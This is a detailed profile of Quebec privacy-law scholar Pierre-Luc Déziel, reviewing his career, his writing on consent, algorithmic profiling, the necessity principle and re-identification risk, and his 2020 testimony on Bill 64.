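# Pierre-Luc Déziel: career and work on privacy law and artificial intelligence

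## Education, university posts and research affiliations

Pierre-Luc Déziel is a professor of information technology law at Université Laval in Quebec City. He studies how new technologies affect the right to privacy. Much of his work concerns health and court records, which researchers want to use in bulk and which reveal a good deal about the people in them. He has written on privacy doctrine and worked with computer scientists and health researchers on artificial intelligence. He also took part in the hearing on Bill 64, Quebec's reform of its privacy statutes. Since March 2025 he has held a Canada Research Chair, a federally funded research professorship, in the protection and "valorisation" of health data. "Valorisation" is a French usage that means putting the data to good use.

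### Education

Déziel studied political science before law. He took a bachelor's degree in political science and economics at McGill University in Montreal, did graduate work at Sciences Po Paris, and studied architecture for a period at the Pratt Institute in Brooklyn. His published profiles give no years for these studies. The first firm date is 2011, when he joined the Centre de recherche en droit public (CRDP), the public law research centre of Université de Montréal. He wrote his doctorate in law at that university under Karim Benyekhlef, who directs its Cyberjustice Laboratory.

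Most of this account comes from two profiles, both titled *Pierre-Luc Déziel*, which disagree on two points. The older is a Université de Montréal page that the Canada Research Chair in Collaborative Culture in Health Law and Policy last updated in October 2017. The newer, a speaker's biography from the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP), lists a 2025 conference talk.

The sources differ first on the Sciences Po degree. The 2017 profile lists one master's, in political theory and history, while IAPP lists a double master's in that field and in international security. *Pierre-Luc Déziel*, from the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), lists a single M.A. in political philosophy. These versions are easy to reconcile if the shorter profiles left out the second field. Speakers also tend to supply their own biographies, which slightly favours IAPP's fuller version.

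The sources also disagree on the date of his thesis, *La protection de la vie privée au temps de la biosécurité*, about privacy in an age of biosecurity. According to a 2017 profile from the Canada Research Chair in Collaborative Culture in Health Law and Policy, he defended it in 2014 and the jury rated it exceptional. The IAPP says he completed it in 2015. Both could be right, since doctoral candidates often defend in one year and receive the degree in the next, after correcting and depositing the final text. Only the university's thesis record could settle the matter. Without it, 2014 is the better date for the defence, because the 2017 profile is closer to the event and mentions the defence specifically.

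None of the profiles mentions a first degree in law or membership of a bar. The doctorate is the only law degree they list.

### Posts in Montreal and at Université Laval

Before he moved to Quebec City, Déziel was the CRDP's scientific coordinator and held a postdoctoral fellowship at the L.R. Wilson Chair in Information Technology and E-Commerce Law, also at Université de Montréal. The exact years of both posts are missing, but he must have worked for the centre during his studies. In its report for 2023, CRDP (2024) lists him among nine people who held positions there as students and returned as researchers after becoming professors at partner universities.

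Déziel continued to work with Benyekhlef after his doctorate, and in 2018 they published *Le droit à la vie privée en droit québécois et canadien*, an 868-page treatise on privacy in Quebec and Canadian law. Castets-Renard (2022) listed it as one of three reference works for a University of Ottawa course, alongside an American textbook on information privacy law and a manual of European data protection law.

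Université Laval hired Déziel in August 2016, according to *Pierre-Luc Déziel*, a profile from the university's Institute Intelligence and Data. He began as an assistant professor, and *Research associates*, an undated list from the Canada Research Chair in Collaborative Culture in Health Law and Policy, still gives that rank. By 2023 he was an associate professor (*professeur agrégé*), according to the opening slide of *Réforme de la circulation et de la protection des renseignements de santé* (2023), a presentation he prepared with Doucet, an adviser at Quebec's health ministry.

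It is uncertain whether he has since become a full professor. ScholarLink's *Dr. Pierre Luc Déziel*, an entry in a machine-generated directory, lists him as one, and it mentions his research chair, so it dates from 2025 or later. But it starts his job at Laval in January 2015, about nineteen months too early, and credits him with a book whose title looks like a garbled version of his thesis title. IAPP still lists him as an associate professor on a page that includes the 2025 talk. Associate professor is therefore the latest rank with good support.

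Université Laval announced thirteen new Canada Research Chairs, including Déziel's, on 20 March 2025 (*Treize nouvelles chaires de recherche du Canada*, 2025). His is a tier 2 chair, meant for emerging scholars whom their peers expect to lead their field. The term is five years, renewable once, with $120,000 a year in the first term and $100,000 a year in the second.

Déziel's work with the chair includes a talk he gave on 26 January 2026 at the research centre of CHU Sainte-Justine, a Montreal hospital (Déziel, 2026, *Contexte légal et éthique de la confidentialité et sécurité des données sensibles*). He told the researchers that privacy law used to look to them like a big bad wolf that would eat their research, and that Quebec's newer health information statute drops the old opposition between access and protection. His slides also advertise a lecture series of the "Chaire DOSA", evidently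 a short name for the same chair, since the series title repeats the words "protection" and "valorisation" of health data. The four sessions, held between January and April 2026, dealt with patient files in Belgium, children's rights in South African medicine, a children's health research network, and the European Health Data Space.

ScholarLink lists four courses taught by Déziel: information and communication technology law (DRT-2306), sociology of law (DRT-2102), advanced legal methodology (DRT-7000), and data protection and security (DRT-7070). The subjects fit his field, but ScholarLink has errors elsewhere, so the list would need to be checked against Laval's course catalogue. The profiles list no graduate students under his supervision.

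In *Étude relative à l'incidence des technologies de l'information et des communications*, Déziel, Zimmermann and Dell'Olio-Delpech examined how information technology affects the training of jurists in Quebec.

### Research affiliations and funders

That study was a working paper of the Cyberjustice Laboratory, which studies what digital tools can do for courts and their users. Benyekhlef's (2026) outline of a summer school at the laboratory, *Cyberjustice et intelligence artificielle*, starts from the costs, delays and complexity that keep people, especially the poorest, away from the justice system. Déziel is a regular researcher at the laboratory, which also lists him among the sub-project chiefs of ACT, a research programme with sixteen sub-projects. The paper on legal training belongs to the fourteenth.

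Déziel co-leads the research area on law, cyberjustice and cybersecurity at OBVIA, a Quebec-based research observatory on the social impacts of artificial intelligence and digital technology. OBVIA and the Fonds de recherche du Québec, the province's research funding agency, funded *La gouvernance des données dans le domaine de la santé* (McAdams-Roy, Després and Déziel, 2021), a 55-page report on whether Quebec should set up a data trust for health information.

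One of his co-authors on that report, the physicist Philippe Després, also leads a project with him on PULSAR, a Laval initiative that gathers research data on sustainable health. OBVIA's *Design and implementation of a new data governance model* describes the plan to find governance models that suit PULSAR's commitment to open science, measure how acceptable they are to everyone involved, and then build one and put it into use. Déziel gave a talk on PULSAR's ethics to Laval researchers in May 2018, in *Les enjeux éthiques relatifs à la gestion des renseignements personnels de santé* (Déziel, 2018), when the project had more than forty researchers, two of them law professors.

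Déziel heads the research area on ethics, confidentiality and social acceptability at the Institute Intelligence and Data (IID), which brings together Laval's researchers on AI and data. He has held this role since 2020, according to ScholarLink. IID also lists him as a member of the university's Institute of Ethics and an associate member of three research chairs, including the Wilson chair, where he had been a postdoctoral fellow.

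Déziel has been affiliated with CIFAR, a Canadian research organization that funds teams across disciplines, since 2023. In July 2023, CIFAR chose two "Solution Networks", one in Quebec and one in Ontario, to work on the responsible use of AI in Canadian health care, and gave each three years of funding (Université Laval, *Des solutions pour développer l'intelligence artificielle dans le secteur de la santé*, 2023). Déziel belongs to the Integrated AI for Health Imaging network. He also co-wrote a 2024 article on PACS-AI, a platform for applying AI to medical images at the point of care.

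The Centre de recherche du CHU de Québec-Université Laval, the research arm of Quebec City's university hospital, lists Déziel as a university researcher in population health. His publications there include a 2026 protocol for a review of ways to follow up trauma survivors after they leave hospital.

Many of these profiles carry no date, so the evidence for his roles in 2026 is uneven:

| Role | Latest evidence | Confirmed for 2026? |
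|---|---|---|
| Professor, Faculty of Law, Université Laval | Déziel, January 2026 | Yes |
| Canada Research Chair | Université Laval, March 2025, for five years; lecture series in 2026 | Yes |
| Researcher, CHU de Québec research centre | Centre de recherche du CHU de Québec-Université Laval, with a 2026 publication | Yes |
| Member, CIFAR Solution Network | CIFAR, with a 2026 copyright line | Probably, though three years from July 2023 end in mid-2026 |
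| Co-lead, OBVIA law area | IAPP, 2025 or later | No |
| Lead, IID ethics area | IAPP, 2025 or later | No |
| Regular researcher, Cyberjustice Laboratory | IAPP, 2025 or later | No |
| Researcher, CRDP | CRDP, September 2024 | No |

A "no" here means only that there is no proof for 2026. He may well still hold all of these positions. The IAPP text could also be older than the talk used to date the page.

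IAPP names the three federal research councils among his funders: the Social Sciences and Humanities Research Council (which had already supported his doctorate), the Natural Sciences and Engineering Research Council, and the Canadian Institutes of Health Research. Quebec's Ministry of Justice has also funded him. Law professors do not usually receive money from the science and health councils, and his funding from them reflects how much of his research he does with people outside law.

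### Personal information and who regulates it

The statutes he works on protect personal information, meaning information that relates to a natural person and makes it possible to identify that person. A name on a medical chart is personal information, and a chart without a name may be too if the birth date and postal code on it match only one patient.

By Déziel's count, Canada has more than 25 statutes on the protection of personal information, and three of them are the main ones in Quebec. The first, from 1982, covers public bodies, including Université Laval, and also gives citizens access to government documents. The university tells its staff in *Protection des renseignements personnels, les règles à respecter à l'Université* that the act governs how they collect, use, share, keep and destroy personal information, and that the university remains responsible for data it gives to a contractor.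 The second, from 1994, covers private businesses. The third, Law 25, was introduced as Bill 64 and amended both earlier statutes.

The third is the health information act of 2023. Déziel and Doucet explain that the rules on health information were previously spread across many laws. Under the new act, care staff can consult the information they need without first asking for the patient's consent, but they are held more strictly accountable for what they consult. Researchers request access through a separate process, and in August 2024 the government made Santé Québec, which runs the public health system, the access centre for their requests.

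The Commission d'accès à l'information (CAI) enforces these laws. It investigates organizations that may have mishandled personal information and hears disputes when a public body refuses someone a document. The CAI marked its fortieth anniversary with a public round table on 31 January 2023, where Déziel and the CAI's president, Diane Poitras, were among the invited speakers. Before the event, he told Université Laval's news service that the worst outcome would be for citizens to decide it was too late or too hard to protect privacy in a digital world.

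Federal privacy law also applies in Quebec. The Privacy Act covers federal departments and agencies, and the Personal Information Protection and Electronic Documents Act (PIPEDA) covers commercial activity, except where a province has a substantially similar law, as Quebec does. Even there, PIPEDA applies to federally regulated industries, such as banks and airlines, and to information that businesses send across provincial or national borders. The Privacy Commissioner of Canada oversees both acts. For example, a Quebec resident's tax file at Revenu Québec comes under Quebec's public-sector act and the CAI, while their file at the Canada Revenue Agency comes under the Privacy Act and the federal commissioner.

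Déziel traces the broader right to privacy underlying the statutes to section 8 of the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms, which protects people against unreasonable searches by the state, to section 5 of Quebec's charter, and to articles 35 to 40 of the province's Civil Code. In his slides, he defines the right as the ability to control how information about us circulates. He says people exercise that control by giving or refusing consent, seeing and correcting their files, and having search results about them de-indexed.

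## Scholarship on the limits of individual control over personal information

Individual control is the idea that the law protects privacy by letting each person decide who may collect and use information about them. Déziel defines privacy in nearly these terms, but much of his legal writing concerns situations where making that decision does little to help people, or where nobody asks them to make it. He first examined this problem in epidemic monitoring.

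### Privacy and disease surveillance

Public health authorities monitor patient information for outbreaks, though patients may never have agreed to that use. The effect of this monitoring on privacy is one of Déziel's main research interests, according to the Canada Research Chair in Collaborative Culture in Health Law and Policy, and was the subject of his doctoral thesis. In May 2018 he published a book with nearly the same title as the thesis, *La protection des renseignements personnels sur la santé au temps de la biosécurité*. It is very probably a revision of the thesis, and he must have updated it after his 2014 defence, since he discusses a 2015 federal anti-terrorism act. The publisher, LexisNexis Canada (2020), reprinted the second chapter in a free legal guide during the COVID-19 pandemic.

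"Biosecurity" here means treating epidemics and biological attacks as matters of national security. Déziel accepts that a rare and devastating outbreak can threaten national security, but he objects to the legal consequences of this approach. Section 7 of the Canadian Charter protects life, liberty and security of the person. A government that infringes it must normally justify the infringement under section 1, partly by showing that it limited the right as little as it reasonably could. On Déziel's reading, courts weigh national security earlier, when they decide whether the government has infringed section 7 at all. They may therefore never consider whether the government could have limited the right less.

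Déziel argues that national security work should face stricter review than emergency measures, though a government may find the security work easier to justify. A national emergency is temporary and involves a threat that has become real. National security work, which includes the search for outbreaks, is permanent and deals with threats that may never materialize. He warns that confusing the two will lead to a permanent state of emergency. His argument covers only the detection of epidemics, not what a government may do once one has begun.

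He also rejects the familiar image of a scale balancing liberty against security. Instead, he uses two models from the American scholars Sam Berger and Jonathan Moreno. Under the coercive model, the state relies on measures such as quarantine, forced vaccination and intrusive surveillance, and justifies them by the benefit to the population. Under the cooperative model, it tries to earn enough trust that people comply voluntarily. Déziel prefers the second, partly out of respect for human dignity and partly because surveillance systems need complete and truthful records, which depend on what patients tell their doctors. Patients who expect their doctors to pass everything on will withhold some information, and the system will detect less. He therefore sees privacy and surveillance as mutually reinforcing, and he thinks Canada leans towards coercion.

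The argument from trust is plausible, but it is a prediction about behaviour, and Déziel supports it mainly with the reasoning of ethicists, lawyers and physicians. It also fits some kinds of surveillance better than others. A doctor who diagnoses a notifiable disease must report it even if the patient objects. Confidentiality may make patients franker on average, but a patient who objects still wants something different from the health authority, so it seems too strong to deny any conflict. Lawrence Gostin, an American public health lawyer whom Déziel criticizes, would add that a state facing a biological attack has no time to wait for volunteers. That objection only partly applies, because quarantine is an emergency measure and Déziel is writing about detection. But Gostin also defends wider surveillance before any attack, and on that point they disagree.

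Déziel's proposals concern syndromic surveillance, which looks for outbreaks in early signs, such as complaints in emergency rooms, before doctors have confirmed a diagnosis. He identifies six privacy risks, including excessive collection, the reuse of information for new purposes, and the re-identification of patients from supposedly de-identified records. He proposes four safeguards:

- Authorities should apply the precautionary principle to privacy risks.
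- Surveillance systems should use de-identified information.
- Organizations should have to sign data-sharing agreements and accept continuing oversight.
- Patients should get tighter confidentiality settings and manage part of their informational privacy themselves.

Only the last of these depends on individual control, and he gives it the most space, about fifteen pages compared with two for the agreements. In June 2020 he returned to disease surveillance with a short guide for OBVIA on COVID-19 exposure notification apps.

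### Algorithmic groups and the reach of consent

In a surveillance system, the information comes from the patient, but software can also draw conclusions about a person from information about other people. Déziel took up this problem in *Les limites du droit à la vie privée à l'ère de l'intelligence artificielle* (2018), an article in *Les Cahiers de propriété intellectuelle*. Its subtitle links algorithmic groups, individual control and the information-processing cycle. An algorithmic group is a set of people whom software puts together because their data are similar, whether or not they would see themselves as a group. The cycle runs from collecting information to analysing it and using it.

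A system can judge someone by such a group in four steps:

1. An organization collects data from a first set of people, with their consent. The data include the trait that it wants to predict.
2. Software finds other features that tend to go with the trait. The people who share those features form a group.
3. The organization obtains the same features from a newcomer, who has disclosed nothing about the trait, and the software places her in the group.
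4. Someone makes a decision about her from the group's average.

A borrower's consent may matter little, as an invented example shows. Suppose 10,000 customers let a lender study their phone records and repayments. Of the 500 who usually top up their phones late at night, 100 (20%) have missed a payment, compared with 475 (5%) of the other 9,500. Marie then applies for a loan and hands over her phone records to prove her identity. She tops up at night because she works night shifts. The lender charges her a higher rate, although four in five people in her group have never missed a payment.

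Marie could have withheld her phone records, though she might not have got the loan. She could not have stopped the 10,000 customers from agreeing to the study, and if she has her own file deleted, the lender still has the pattern. A right of correction doesn't help her either, because the record is accurate and she does top up at night. A stricter rule might require the lender to ask her permission before scoring her, so that she would at least know about it, but an applicant who needs the money will probably agree.

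It matters whether the law counts the lender's inference as personal information. The score in Marie's file is tied to her name, so there is a strong case that she should be able to see and challenge it. The underlying pattern identifies nobody, so a statute built around personal information may not cover it. Practising lawyers are already considering the status of inferences. Members of the privacy group at the law firm Borden Ladner Gervais gave AI-generated inferences their own heading in *Revue des décisions marquantes de l'année 2022 en matière de vie privée* (2023).

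Discrimination law may also fail to cover the harm, because topping up at night is not a protected characteristic like race, gender or disability. McGill's Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy makes this point about inferred groups in general. It adds that software may form groups without the analysts' knowledge, and that it is hard to establish whether a given person has been profiled or discriminated against.

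The Cyberjustice Laboratory's course outline *Cours 9* includes Déziel's article on the same reading list as a 2013 paper by Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel, who predicted private traits from digital records of behaviour. Their data came from Facebook users who had volunteered, but researchers can apply such a model to people who did not.

### Estimating the risk of reoffending

Judging people by group has heavier consequences in criminal justice. Déziel's other 2018 article, *L'utilisation de renseignements personnels dans le contexte de la justice prédictive*, deals with actuarial tools that estimate the risk of reoffending. The builders of such a tool follow a set of released offenders, record which features go with a new conviction, and assign points to each feature. If 40 of every 100 past offenders with seven points reoffended, the tool gives a new person with seven points a risk of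 40%. That figure can be quite accurate for the group without showing whether this particular person will reoffend.

Consent offers even less protection in criminal justice than it does at a bank. Much of the information comes from police and court files, which the accused did not choose to create, and refusing an assessment may hurt a prisoner's chances of release. He can dispute an error in his own file, but he has no say over the records of the earlier offenders with whom the tool compares him.

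A duty on the institution can work better than individual control, as the Supreme Court of Canada's decision in *Ewert v. Canada* (2018) shows. Jeffrey Ewert, a Métis prisoner, objected that the federal prison service assessed him with tools that nobody had shown to be valid for Indigenous people. The Court held that the service had breached its statutory duty to take all reasonable steps to keep its information about offenders accurate, because it had failed to check its tools. Whether Ewert had consented to them did not affect the result.

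### The necessity principle and machine learning

The necessity principle, another duty of this kind, allows an organization to collect only the personal information it needs for a stated purpose. In Quebec, a customer's consent does not exempt a company from this duty. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation similarly requires personal data to be adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary for its purpose. Déziel devoted *Est-ce bien nécessaire ?* (2020) to the principle and the challenges that artificial intelligence and very large datasets pose for it.

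The main difficulty is timing. To apply the principle, someone has to compare the information with the purpose before collecting it, but with machine learning, an organization often finds out what is useful only afterwards. In the invented example, the lender had no reason to think phone top-ups were related to credit until it had analysed thousands of phone records. A strict regulator would have barred the collection as unnecessary. Once the lender has its result, it can argue that the records are necessary because its predictions get worse without them.

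Neither reading is satisfactory. The strict one rules out unexpected findings, which would hurt medical researchers at least as much as lenders. But if anything that improves a prediction counts as necessary, the principle forbids very little. An organization can also weaken it by stating its purpose broadly, since almost any record might help to "improve services". It seems more sensible to ask whether the purpose is important enough to justify the intrusion, although reasonable people will disagree about the answer. Déziel has proposed a test of relevance for researchers as part of his contribution to Quebec's privacy reform.

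Quebec's regulator, the Commission d'accès à l'information, also observed that the province's privacy statutes long predate AI systems and that AI raises doubts about whether they can protect people in some contexts. It wanted the statutes amended, but without special rules for AI, so that they would stay technology-neutral. Its first example was the limit on collection.

### Control under section 8 of the Charter

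Control has a different role when the police obtain the information, because it helps determine whether section 8 of the Canadian Charter, the protection against unreasonable search or seizure, applies. Courts first ask whether the person had a reasonable expectation of privacy in what the police examined. They consider all the circumstances, including what the information could reveal and how much control the person had over it. Without such an expectation, section 8 offers no protection. If the expectation existed, the court then asks whether the search was reasonable, which normally means that a reasonable law authorized it and the police carried it out reasonably.

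Judges disagree about how much weight control should carry at the first stage. In *R. v. Marakah* (2017), the police had found a man's text messages on the recipient's phone, which the sender did not control. A majority of the Supreme Court still held that he could reasonably expect privacy in the conversation, and treated control as one factor among several. The dissenting judges gave his lack of control much more weight and would have ruled against him. Under their view, people would have weaker protection for much of what they send to others.

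Déziel wrote on this question in *Clarifying the Role of 'Control' in Section 8 Jurisprudence* (2022), a chapter in a collection on digital privacy and the Charter edited by Hunt and Diab. "Control" has two meanings in these cases, which is one source of confusion. It can refer to a fact, such as who holds the phone, or to a claim that a person ought to have a say in who reads the messages. The sender in *Marakah* had lost control in the first sense and went to court to assert it in the second. A judge who requires the first kind of control before recognizing the second will deny protection to the people who most need it. The title suggests that Déziel wanted to repair the concept of control rather than abandon it.

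The right to be forgotten is meant to give people back some control over personal information after it has been published. The Centre for Free Expression (2026) describes a person who faced stigma and lost job opportunities because searches for their name kept showing old criminal charges. European Union law gives people a right to have such results removed, or de-indexed, in certain circumstances. The Centre finds no similarly explicit right in Canada and thinks that one might violate freedom of expression. Quebec has gone further than the rest of the country with Law 25, which allows people to request de-indexing in some cases. None of the five publications that CIFAR lists for Déziel is about de-indexing. Neither is *JUDGEBERT* (Beauchemin, Albert-Rochette, Khoury and colleagues, 2025), a paper he co-wrote on whether simplified legal texts keep their meaning.

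### The case for keeping individual control central

Many people want control over their information, including people who are happy to share it. The lessons Déziel listed in his 2018 talk on PULSAR included that people are willing to share health information for research, that they value individual consent, and that they clearly want to know who has consulted their data. Control also lets a patient refuse a request immediately, whereas a complaint to the regulator takes time and requires her to know about the problem.

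A more awkward argument for control comes from Déziel's book, where he criticizes paternalism because the state substitutes its judgement for the individual's. Experts who decide which uses of health data are acceptable do much the same thing. A patient may refuse for reasons that a committee finds odd, and those reasons no longer count under a system without consent.

His four safeguards offer at least part of an answer. De-identification, data-sharing agreements and oversight bind an organization regardless of what the patient has agreed to, and the fourth gives patients some personal control. In 2023 he told Université Laval that Quebec protects privacy better and better, though there is more to do. According to CIFAR, he now aims to measure what people expect when others use their information and to draw practical lessons for how Canada defines privacy rights. Such research could bring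 rules closer to what the public wants when asking everyone is impractical. It would help patients with unusual wishes less, because the rules would still be made for the typical patient.

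## Advice on Quebec's privacy reform

When Quebec began to rewrite its privacy statutes in 2020, Déziel contributed to a white paper in the spring and testified in September before a committee of the National Assembly, the province's legislature. Most of his testimony concerned academic research, which often uses records from people whose consent would be hard to get.

### The white paper on artificial intelligence

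On 5 February 2020 the CAI launched a consultation on 17 draft principles for AI and personal information. In its consultation document, *Intelligence artificielle*, the regulator also asked several questions about research: how a limit on collection could work for systems that need large and varied training data, whether developers could ever use personal information when they cannot get consent, and whether the law should punish people who re-identify de-identified records.

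OBVIA compiled comments from some of its members into a white paper. According to Justicia's *Rethinking the protection of personal information in light of the challenges* (2020), the contributors were researchers in law, computer engineering and health, and the white paper incorporated detailed comments from the Cyberjustice Laboratory. OBVIA wanted to explain the legal and technical issues to a wide audience and propose an interdisciplinary approach to them. IID's *A White Paper on the Challenges of Privacy* lists Déziel among the participants, along with Philippe Després and the computer scientist Richard Khoury.

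Neither notice sets out the recommendations or identifies who wrote which part, so Déziel's contribution is unknown. The regulator's account of the consultation, *Intelligence artificielle et protection des renseignements personnels* (2021), names no respondents. Some respondents called the necessity principle outdated or confusing, and suggested asking whether an inference about someone was reasonable. Déziel has published similar criticism of the principle, but other people held the same view. The CAI kept the principle but dropped a proposed ban on AI systems with malicious purposes, which respondents had found too vague to apply.

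The CAI says it used the consultation to prepare its brief on Bill 64. Ideas from the white paper may therefore have reached legislators through that brief, though no document shows which ones did.

### The hearing on Bill 64

The government introduced Bill 64 on 12 June 2020. In its press release, *Projet de loi 64* (2020), it promised to give citizens back "full control" of their personal information. The Committee on Institutions held four days of hearings that September, and Déziel appeared for 45 minutes on the 24th (IID, *Our researcher Pierre-Luc Déziel in a parliamentary committee*).

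Déziel seems to have left no written submission. The Assemblée nationale du Québec's *Briefs tabled under the order to the committee* (2020) lists 49 briefs, none of them under his name or OBVIA's. The main written account of his testimony is *Summary of Special Consultations and Public Hearings on Québec's Bill 64*, by the law firm Borden Ladner Gervais (BLG). The first witness on its list is BLG's own lawyer Éloïse Gratton, who argued for less reliance on consent. There is no obvious sign that the firm slanted Déziel's testimony, but it paraphrased and condensed it, so the Assembly's video is a better source for his exact words.

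### Re-identification risk

Bill 64 distinguished de-identified information from anonymized information. De-identified information, which the bill called "depersonalized", has lost direct identifiers such as names, but someone might still work out whom it concerns. An organization could use it for research without consent. Information counted as anonymized only if it could never again be used to identify the person, directly or indirectly. Once the original purpose had ended, an organization could anonymize information and keep it indefinitely instead of destroying it.

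Déziel found these definitions too vague and proposed to base them on re-identification risk. An invented hospital file shows how to calculate that risk:

| Record | Age band | Sex | District | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40–49 | F | Limoilou | Asthma |
| 2 | 40–49 | F | Limoilou | Diabetes |
| 3 | 40–49 | F | Limoilou | Depression |
| 4 | 40–49 | F | Limoilou | Hypertension |
| 5 | 40–49 | F | Limoilou | Migraine |
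| 6 | 80–89 | M | Sillery | Parkinson's disease |

Suppose a man knows that his neighbour, a woman of 43 from Limoilou, is in the file. Her record matches four others on age band, sex and district, so he has a one-in-five chance of picking the right one. In general, if *k* records share the same features, the chance is 1/*k*. The record of the man from Sillery matches no other, so anyone who knows his age and district can find his diagnosis with certainty.

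A legal threshold has to specify whether it limits the average risk or the highest. The average risk in this file is (5 × 1/5 + 1) / 6, or about 33%, but the risk for the man from Sillery is 100%. The file would pass under a rule that capped only the average at 40%. The hospital could protect him by merging districts and widening the age bands, but researchers could then no longer compare districts.

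The calculation also depends on what outsiders know. If the file included months of birth, each of the five women might have a unique record. A low risk of re-identification also does not rule out every harm. If all five women had diabetes, the neighbour would learn the woman's diagnosis without picking out her record.

### Is a low risk enough?

Déziel told the committee that researchers can often make the risk of identifying someone very low, but that data with no risk almost do not exist. Under a strict definition, hardly anything would count as anonymized. He suggested that the term should also cover data with a small remaining risk, and pointed to Ontario's health privacy law as a model. The test in that law is whether it is reasonably foreseeable in the circumstances that someone could use the information to identify a person. BLG describes this as a specific threshold, but the statute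 gives no number.

Déziel (2019) had discussed a similar test a year earlier in *Les modèles du contrôle et des biens communs*, where he quoted *Gordon v. Canada* (2008), a Federal Court decision under the federal Privacy Act. The court held that information concerns an identifiable individual when there is a serious possibility that someone could identify that person from it, alone or combined with other sources.

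The Ligue des droits et libertés, a Quebec civil liberties organization, distrusted anonymization altogether. In its 2020 brief, *Consultations particulières et auditions publiques au sujet du projet de loi 64*, it cited a 2019 study by Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye. Using their model, they estimated that 15 demographic attributes would be enough to re-identify 99.98% of Americans in any dataset. This is strong evidence against publishing detailed records about individuals, but it is less relevant to a file with three broad attributes, like the one above, or to records that only a few researchers can consult.

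The Ligue also argued that people provide information for a particular purpose, and that an organization that keeps the information afterwards has in effect expropriated it. This objection would apply even to a perfectly anonymized file.

The regulator was sceptical too. In its brief, *Projet de loi no 64, Loi modernisant des dispositions législatives* (2020), the CAI wanted a clearer definition of "depersonalized" and asked the government to remove "anonymized" from the bill. Because of AI, it doubted that any anonymization could be permanent. If the government kept the term, the CAI wanted the law to include criteria for it.

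All three accepted that some risk usually remains. The main question is whether a very low risk should be enough to release an organization from its duties under privacy law. Déziel's answer seems reasonable for files that stay in a secure research environment, where someone can withdraw access if the risk rises. It is harder to defend for published files, because nobody can recall the copies when a new method or dataset makes them easier to re-identify.

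### Who should authorize research without consent?

Under the old law, researchers who wanted to obtain personal information without consent had to apply to the CAI. The regulator could approve a request if the proposed use was not frivolous, the research required identifiable information, and the researchers would keep it confidential.

Bill 64 removed this prior approval. The organization holding the information could disclose it after a privacy impact assessment, a study of how a project would affect the people concerned. The assessment had to establish five things:

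- The research needs information in a form that identifies people.
- It would be unreasonable to require their consent.
- The aim of the research outweighs its effect on their privacy.
- The researchers will keep the information confidential.
- The organization will disclose only the necessary information.

The organization and the researchers then had to sign an agreement and send it to the CAI. The agreement took effect 30 days after the CAI received it.

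Déziel wanted faster access for researchers, but he did not think this change would provide it. He thought it left researchers to interpret the law without the expertise to do so, and that the uncertainty from their differing interpretations would cause new delays. Karl Delwaide and Antoine Aylwin, lawyers at the firm Fasken, disagreed. They told the committee that the bill was an improvement because the CAI lacked the resources to process requests promptly.

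Déziel proposed authorizing a research programme as a whole instead of each project separately. Researchers would get broader access to data after taking privacy training. An audit committee, or the CAI if it had the resources, would regularly check how they used the data, and databases would verify the identity of anyone who logged in. He again cited Ontario as a precedent for giving trained researchers a general authorization.

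For example, a team studying the complications of diabetes might notice an unexpected link with hearing loss. Under project-by-project approval, it would have to write a new protocol and apply again. With a programme authorization, it could investigate the link immediately. Déziel said applications had become so specific that researchers needed access to the data before they could write them.

He also wanted researchers to have to show relevance instead of necessity, because they often cannot say in advance what they will need. The diabetes team could then get hearing test results because they bear on complications, without first proving that the study would fail otherwise. Quebec law already had a basis for this idea in Article 37 of the Civil Code, which Déziel had quoted in his 2019 slides. It lets anyone who keeps a file on another person collect only information relevant to the file's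 stated purpose. But almost anything in a patient's chart might bear on some complication, so relevance is a loose limit in medicine, and his proposal would rely heavily on the audits.

The Ligue agreed that the existing process was slow and cumbersome. It noted that the CAI had reported a 159% rise in files for research authorizations in 2018–2019. It proposed simplifying the process, giving the CAI more staff, and making the CAI the single office for all requests. It called the bill's approach self-regulation. It objected that review by a research ethics committee seemed optional and that applicants did not have to show that their research served the common good.

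According to BLG, the organization that discloses the information must assess whether the research outweighs its effect on privacy, while the applicant supplies the arguments. The Ligue therefore overstated the applicant's role when it wrote that the applicant would decide. Its concern remains, however, because a hospital may want the research as much as the applicant does.

The CAI was less definite in the summary of its brief, saying that some of the bill's disclosure rules needed rethinking if they were to help research and still protect people well.

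Déziel and the Ligue both objected to the way the bill reduced the CAI's role, but they disagreed about whether someone should approve every disclosure in advance, or approve the researchers and check on them later. Prior approval can stop a bad project before anyone sees a record, rather than detecting the damage afterward as an audit does. But audits are better than prior approval at showing how a team handles the data over the following years.

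In his 2019 slides, Déziel described research data as a common good that careless users can "pollute" by damaging public trust, so one team's misconduct makes the data less available to everyone. That argument supports both audits and some independent check before access begins. He suggested to the committee that access could depend on a researcher's experience and recognition by peers. This would favour established researchers, and a good scientific reputation is weak evidence of good data security.

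### The regulator's powers and the right to be forgotten

Déziel supported the CAI's new powers, including fines that it could adjust to the size of the organization and the gravity of the offence. He said the CAI also needed more resources. The CAI said the same in its brief and asked for stable long-term funding.

He also suggested adding the advancement of research to the CAI's mission, since its critics often accuse it of being overprotective. The change might produce more balanced decisions, but the CAI would then have to both promote and police research.

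Déziel did not oppose a right to be forgotten, and trusted judges to balance it against freedom of expression. The Ligue was more cautious, accepting some form of the right for children but reserving its position on adults. It also did not want private companies to decide what to remove. Déziel's reliance on judges only partly addresses that concern, because search engines normally receive removal requests long before judges do.

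### What Quebec law provides as of 2026

Members approved Bill 64 in principle by 120 votes to 0 in October 2020 and passed it with amendments by 116 to 0 on 21 September 2021, according to the Assemblée nationale du Québec. Most of the resulting act, known as Law 25, came into force two years later. The government added a regulation on anonymization in May 2024, and the health information act took effect that July.

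| Déziel's position in 2020 | Quebec law in 2026 | Did the law follow it? |
|---|---|---|
| Define anonymized information by re-identification risk | The remaining risk must be very low, but need not be zero | Largely |
| Authorize research programmes | Health researchers apply for a specific project | No |
| Give trained and audited researchers broader access | No general status of this kind | No |
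| Replace necessity with relevance for research | Organizations may disclose only necessary information | No |
| Give the CAI more resources | Stronger powers, with funding left to the budget | Unclear |
| Support the CAI's new powers | Fines of up to $10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater, without going to court | Yes |
| Accept a right to be forgotten | A right to de-indexing in some cases | Yes |

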